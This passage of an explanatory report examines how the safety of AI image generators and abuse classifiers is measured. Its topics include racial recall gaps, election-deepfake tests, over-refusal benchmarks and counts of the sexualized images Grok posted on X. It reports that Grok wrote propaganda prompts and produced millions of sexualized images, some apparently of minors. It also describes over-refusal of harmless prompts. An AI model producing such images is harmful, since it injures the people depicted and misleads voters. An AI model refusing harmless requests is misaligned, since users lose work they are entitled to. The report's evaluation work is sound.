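OpenAI also broke down its offline results by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged Black about 2.5 to 4 times as often as images tagged with other racial groups.

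This could easily go unnoticed in an overall recall figure. If 5% of the harmful images were tagged Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, overall recall would still be 87%.

Live review wouldn't reveal the gap either. Suppose users upload 1,000 abuse images of Black children and 1,000 of other children, and the classifier catches 613 and 880, respectively. Reviewers see only those 1,493 images, all correctly flagged, and 41% of them show Black children. The classifier looks equally reliable for both groups, and abuse of Black children looks less common than it is. If the company then trained its next classifier on the confirmed images, the training data would underrepresent Black children.

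Rodriguez and colleagues write that if the test set is "true to life", abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Since other developers don't publish such cards, nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere because researchers have found demographic differences in text moderation and image filtering for years.

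Their overall verdict is favourable, but they aren't entirely disinterested. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, and she and two co-authors had publicly called for model cards of this kind seven months earlier. That doesn't weaken their criticism of the racial gap, because the criticism reflects badly on a product that ROOST helped to launch.

The breakdown doesn't explain the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure what people look like, so the tag is a rough guide to the visual information the classifier receives. They also suggest that classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, would probably perform differently.

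Differences other than race between the groups' images could explain some of the gap. ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. Suppose its recall were 55% for them and 90% for everyone else. Recall would be 86.5% for a group in which 10% of the images showed very young children, and would fall to about 62% only if 80% did. Age could therefore explain the whole gap only if the share of very young children differed greatly between the groups. OpenAI could check this by comparing racial groups within each age band.

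The classifier may also give lower scores to images of people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues found that older classifiers for sexual content flagged harmless photographs of darker-skinned people less often. Lower scores reduce both false alarms and correct detections, so the two results may have a common cause. If so, lowering the threshold for everyone would narrow the gap, but reviewers would have to look at many more harmless images.

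### What other companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it detected and reported 859 images to NCMEC between 15 April 2024 and 31 March 2025, or about two and a half a day. It found them by hash matching on its own services, so the count excludes new material and anything uploaded through partners, which run their own screening.

Anthropic gives the count of 859 without the number of images uploaded or an estimate of how many it missed. A count twice as high next year could mean that Claude had more users, that the list of known images had grown, or that more people were uploading abuse material. ROOST similarly warns that national totals of reports may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse doesn't.

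Almost no error rates for child-safety classifiers were published before OpenAI's card. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material. Thorn's and Google's made up the great majority of those that platforms had disclosed using. Customers often couldn't find out whether they were buying a classifier trained on verified abuse images or a nudity detector combined with a model that estimates age.

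A combined system catches an image only when both models are right, so a customer should measure the recall of the whole system. If each model catches 90% of the images it should and their mistakes are unrelated, the system catches only 81%. A vendor that published recall for its nudity detector alone would overstate how much the product catches.

Vendors have two common reasons for not publishing their figures. The first is that offenders could exploit the weaknesses the figures reveal. François and colleagues reply that determined offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that services should rely on several layers of defence. The second is that no vendor wants to be the first to release imperfect figures, so OpenAI's card may also influence other vendors.

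One proposal is for a trusted body such as NCMEC to hold a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get results by type of image and demographic group, without access to the images. Customers could then compare vendors on the same material. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started research into the accuracy of existing detection tools.

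A closed server would still measure offline recall. Its test set would consist of images that police, platforms or members of the public had found in past cases. It would not include images that no one has found, and classifiers may be worst at detecting those.

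## Outside tests and counts of what deployed generators produce

Without access to a company's uploads or blocked requests, outsiders can measure its image generator in two ways. They can send a fixed list of prompts to the public product and record the results, or collect images that users have already published and count the harmful ones. The first method can give a failure rate, but only for the tester's own prompts. The second shows how much harmful material real users made, but not how much the filter stopped.

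### The Brennan Center's election prompts

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether six image generators would make fake evidence for familiar false claims, such as mass fraud with mail ballots. It ran the tests in spring 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections.

Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described its method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would work in any image tool. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote them. The prompts are therefore one chatbot's simulation of what a propagandist would request.

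In spring, all six tools produced fake election material. Norden told Hendrix that each made "at least a decent number" of deceptive images, many of them very convincing. That description can't be turned into a failure rate, because it could fit a tool that failed on 15 of the 100 prompts or one that failed on 90. Norden also didn't say how many times the team sent each prompt, which matters because a generator may refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time.

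The October round repeated the spring tests. OpenAI was the only company that "showed real safety improvements", according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026) in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*. The table combines details from Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, and an EconoTimes news report, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

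| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Fakes | Little change |

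Two tools got worse, one got better and three stayed much the same, so the title "More Willing than Ever" is stronger than this breakdown supports. The Meta AI result also comes from a single prompt. If Meta AI had a 50% chance of refusing that prompt in both rounds, there would be a 25% chance of it refusing in April and complying in October, even with no change to the product. Sending the prompt 20 times in each round would have largely settled whether its refusal rate had changed.

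### What counts as a failure

The Brennan Center's researchers were looking for images that could deceive voters, not for a filter's mistakes. Gemini's filter may have passed the same prompts in October as in spring, but the fakes became more useful to a propagandist once the visible watermark was gone. ChatGPT improved by drawing cartoons rather than by blocking more prompts, and OpenAI's September test would probably have counted such a cartoon as a safe image. Only Meta AI switched from refusing a request to producing a picture.

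Sometimes a tool neither refuses a prompt nor fully carries it out. When the researchers requested a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, the image tool Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, according to Ahmed. Suppose a tool refuses 30 of 100 prompts, softens 20 in this way and fully carries out the other 50. Its refusal rate is 30%, but its failure rate is 50% if softened pictures count as safe and 70% if they don't.

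The result can also depend on which version of a product the tester opens, so a single figure for "ChatGPT" would have hidden differences between its versions. In the first round, ChatGPT's slower, more deliberative version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while the faster version did not require one. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

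A vendor's rules may also permit election images. During the tests, Grok answered that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden thinks this came from Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions xAI gives the model, which the company has published online. In a more recent run, Grok left out the explanation but still wrote the 100 prompts. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence of company policy. But if xAI does allow such content, a fake ballot picture from Grok isn't a filter error, and retraining the classifier on the same rules wouldn't prevent it. Ahmed argues that companies should change the rules and treat elections with extra caution.

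Policies on political pictures vary widely. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures of fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes the major platforms' restrictions as a "patchwork". In another study of three platforms, one did not restrict images of politicians, one blocked prompts that named them, and one rewrote prompts to remove the names. Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content* reports that one platform went from no moderation to blocking nearly all such images two weeks before an election, without announcing the change. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to how the same product behaves a month later.

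### An 80% failure rate beside OpenAI's 1.09%

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, sent 40 prompts about the US presidential election to each of four image generators. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, or about 66 of 160.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has run several tests with false claims from its own database. It also sells safety products to AI companies, so it has some commercial interest in finding failures. In an early test with 20 prompts, Grok produced misleading images for 16, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2. With only 20 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94% for Grok, 23% to 68% for Midjourney and 1% to 32% for DALL-E. The difference between Grok and DALL-E is probably real because their ranges don't overlap, but Midjourney's range overlaps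 with both. In a later test, Google's Nano Banana Pro produced an image for all 30 false claims on the first attempt.

In October 2026, OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The generator was probably ChatGPT Images 2.5. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that harmful images from that model reached the user on 1.09% of adversarial prompts.

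Both figures could be correct, because the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of harm. NewsGuard counted images that supported a false claim, while OpenAI counted images that broke its own rules and that its grader judged to carry a real risk. A fake photograph of a candidate in an embarrassing situation contains no nudity, gore or instructions for a crime, so it could pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's. If a tenth of OpenAI's prompts had resembled NewsGuard's, and OpenAI had judged the results as NewsGuard did, its overall rate would have been about 9%.

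NewsGuard's result also seems to conflict with the Brennan Center's finding, from the same month, that ChatGPT had improved. The most likely explanation is that the two tests covered different subjects. The improvement Ahmed reports concerns prompts about election fraud, while NewsGuard asked about individual candidates. OpenAI may have trained its model to be careful with images of ballot boxes and government memos but not of candidates. NewsGuard may also count a cartoon as a failure if it repeats the false claim.

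No such comparison is possible for Google, which publishes no safety rates for its image generators.

Tests that use a fixed list of prompts can understate what a determined user could obtain. Testers who adapt their requests generally report more failures, partly because they make more attempts.

### Tests with harmless prompts

A fixed list of prompts can also measure over-refusal. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, a benchmark of 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, spread over nine categories of harm, plus 1,785 harmful ones. They tested several leading image generators and found over-refusal widespread across the categories. Rewriting the harmless prompts to avoid refusals often changed their meaning, so the user might get an image of something they hadn't asked for.

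Using both lists shows how many harmless prompts a cautious generator refuses along with the harmful ones. Suppose one generator refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. The first refuses 179 more harmful prompts than the second, but also 1,610 more harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would rank the first generator higher and would not reveal its main fault, which is how often it refuses harmless prompts.

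As with harmful prompts, the over-refusal rate on such a list differs from the rate users see. If one in 50 harmless requests in ordinary use resembled those on the list, and the generator refused 40% of these and accepted all the others, it would refuse 0.8% of harmless requests overall.

The platform that began blocking nearly all images of politicians shows why election tests need harmless prompts as well. A test of only deceptive requests would have shown a great improvement, but users who wanted an ordinary portrait of a senator or a cartoon for a school newspaper would probably have found the service much worse.

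The generators in *OVERT* are older than those in the 2026 election tests, so its results don't describe current products. OpenAI's over-refusal figures date from 2025 and don't describe them either. Outsiders could measure over-refusal in current products fairly easily, since harmless prompts are legal to send and a tester can see every refusal.

### Counting Grok's published images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them without prompting Grok themselves.

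The best-known count is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Its researchers worked as follows:

1. They drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January.
2. An AI tool classified each image as sexualized or not. The definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.
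3. For images of children, they used an AI-assisted process and then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18.
4. They multiplied the share in the sample by the total number of images.

The tool classified 12,995 images (65%) as sexualized, which gives an estimate of about 3 million over the 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images over the same period.

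### How uncertain the 3 million is

With 20,000 images, chance has little effect on the main estimate. The 95% range is about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, and its range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors by the AI tool matter much more than sampling error. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool but doesn't report its precision and recall separately. The true number of sexualized images is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall are both 95%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the estimate of 3 million is right. An F1 of 95% could also mean a precision of 100% and a recall of 90.5%, in which case the true number is about 3.3 million. If those two values are reversed, it is about 2.7 million. The possible error from the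 tool is about ten times the sampling error, and it could be larger if the images used to test the tool were easier to classify than Grok's.

The definition may matter most, because it includes swimwear. If an adult asked for a picture of herself in a swimsuit on a beach, it would count, and so would a picture of a fictional person in a bikini. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they say they can't estimate how many people consented or how many pictures were already sexualized before Grok edited them.

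Two other groups used narrower definitions and got lower shares. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed 525,000 images for the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. One AI model found the images that contained women, and another classified those as sexual or not. The article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model was probably OpenAI's moderation classifier, which defines sexual content as content meant to arouse. The reporters checked a selection by hand and called their estimate conservative. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) counted people in "minimal attire".

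| Count | Dates of the images | Images analysed | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

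Bouchaud found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those showed people presenting as women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues, although the dates of the two sets of images barely overlap.

The hourly counts differ more. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. The estimate of 3 million averages about 11,400 an hour. Oh may have used a stricter definition or measured a quieter day. Even the lower rate would be about 160,000 images a day, so the main conclusion holds with either count.

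The figures for children are harder to compare. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5% figure covers only sexualized images of people who were clearly under 18.

Such counts also depend on when researchers collect the posts, because platforms and users delete them. By 15 January, only 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still publicly accessible, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

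### Why the count gives no block rate

Grok produced and posted all 3 million images. A refused request leaves no image, so it can't appear in the sample. The published images would look the same whether Grok had refused 300,000 or 27 million other requests that would have led to sexualized images. Its safeguards would have stopped 9% of the total in the first case and 90% in the second.

The number of harmful images can also rise without any change in the filter. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase from 311,762 in the previous nine. If the mix of requests and the filter's recall had stayed the same, the number of harmful images that got through would also have risen fourteenfold.

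X offers outsiders a little more information than most services because many users made their requests in public posts. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% of which concerned images of women. Researchers could in principle check how many such requests led to a picture. But when no picture follows, they often can't tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, the user had reached a daily limit or a technical error occurred. Requests in Grok's separate app and on its website are private.

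*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes. If xAI's rules allowed that at the time, its filter may have applied them correctly to a large share of the 3 million images, which would then not be classifier errors. The people in the photographs were harmed just as much, but xAI could have had a high block rate under its own rules while Grok produced millions of sexualized images.

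### xAI's response and what changed

The first acknowledgement came from Grok's own account. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that the account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account posts the chatbot's output, so it isn't clear whether anyone at xAI wrote the statement. X and its owner, xAI, did not respond to questions from Conger and colleagues.

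On 8 or 9 January, the company limited image generation on X to paying users, although the standalone app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The editing ban applied worldwide, but X blocked the generation of new images of the same kind only where they were illegal. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

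*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. The restriction X announced on 14 January cannot explain the whole fall unless it took effect before the announcement. The payment requirement probably contributed by changing who could make requests. Some users may also have stopped asking for such images once governments began investigating.

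A falling share can also understate the improvement. If Grok had posted a million images in one week, 50% of them sexualized, and 100,000 in a later week, 10% of them sexualized, the share would have fallen by 80% but the number of sexualized images would have fallen by 98%.

Conger and colleagues found that under the new rule, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions on X didn't cover Grok's own app or website, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of user-generated content from Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. That share is much higher than the figure of under 10% for X, possibly because the analysis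 covered images made in the app or on the website.

Reuters tested the new restrictions with prompts instead of counting posts. Nine reporters asked Grok for sexualized images of people, and it sometimes complied even when they said the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). By then, Grok's public account had stopped producing "the same flood" of these images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters' prompts showed that Grok could still produce them, even though public posts alone could have suggested that X had mostly solved the problem. Neither method shows how many of these images users were still making in private.
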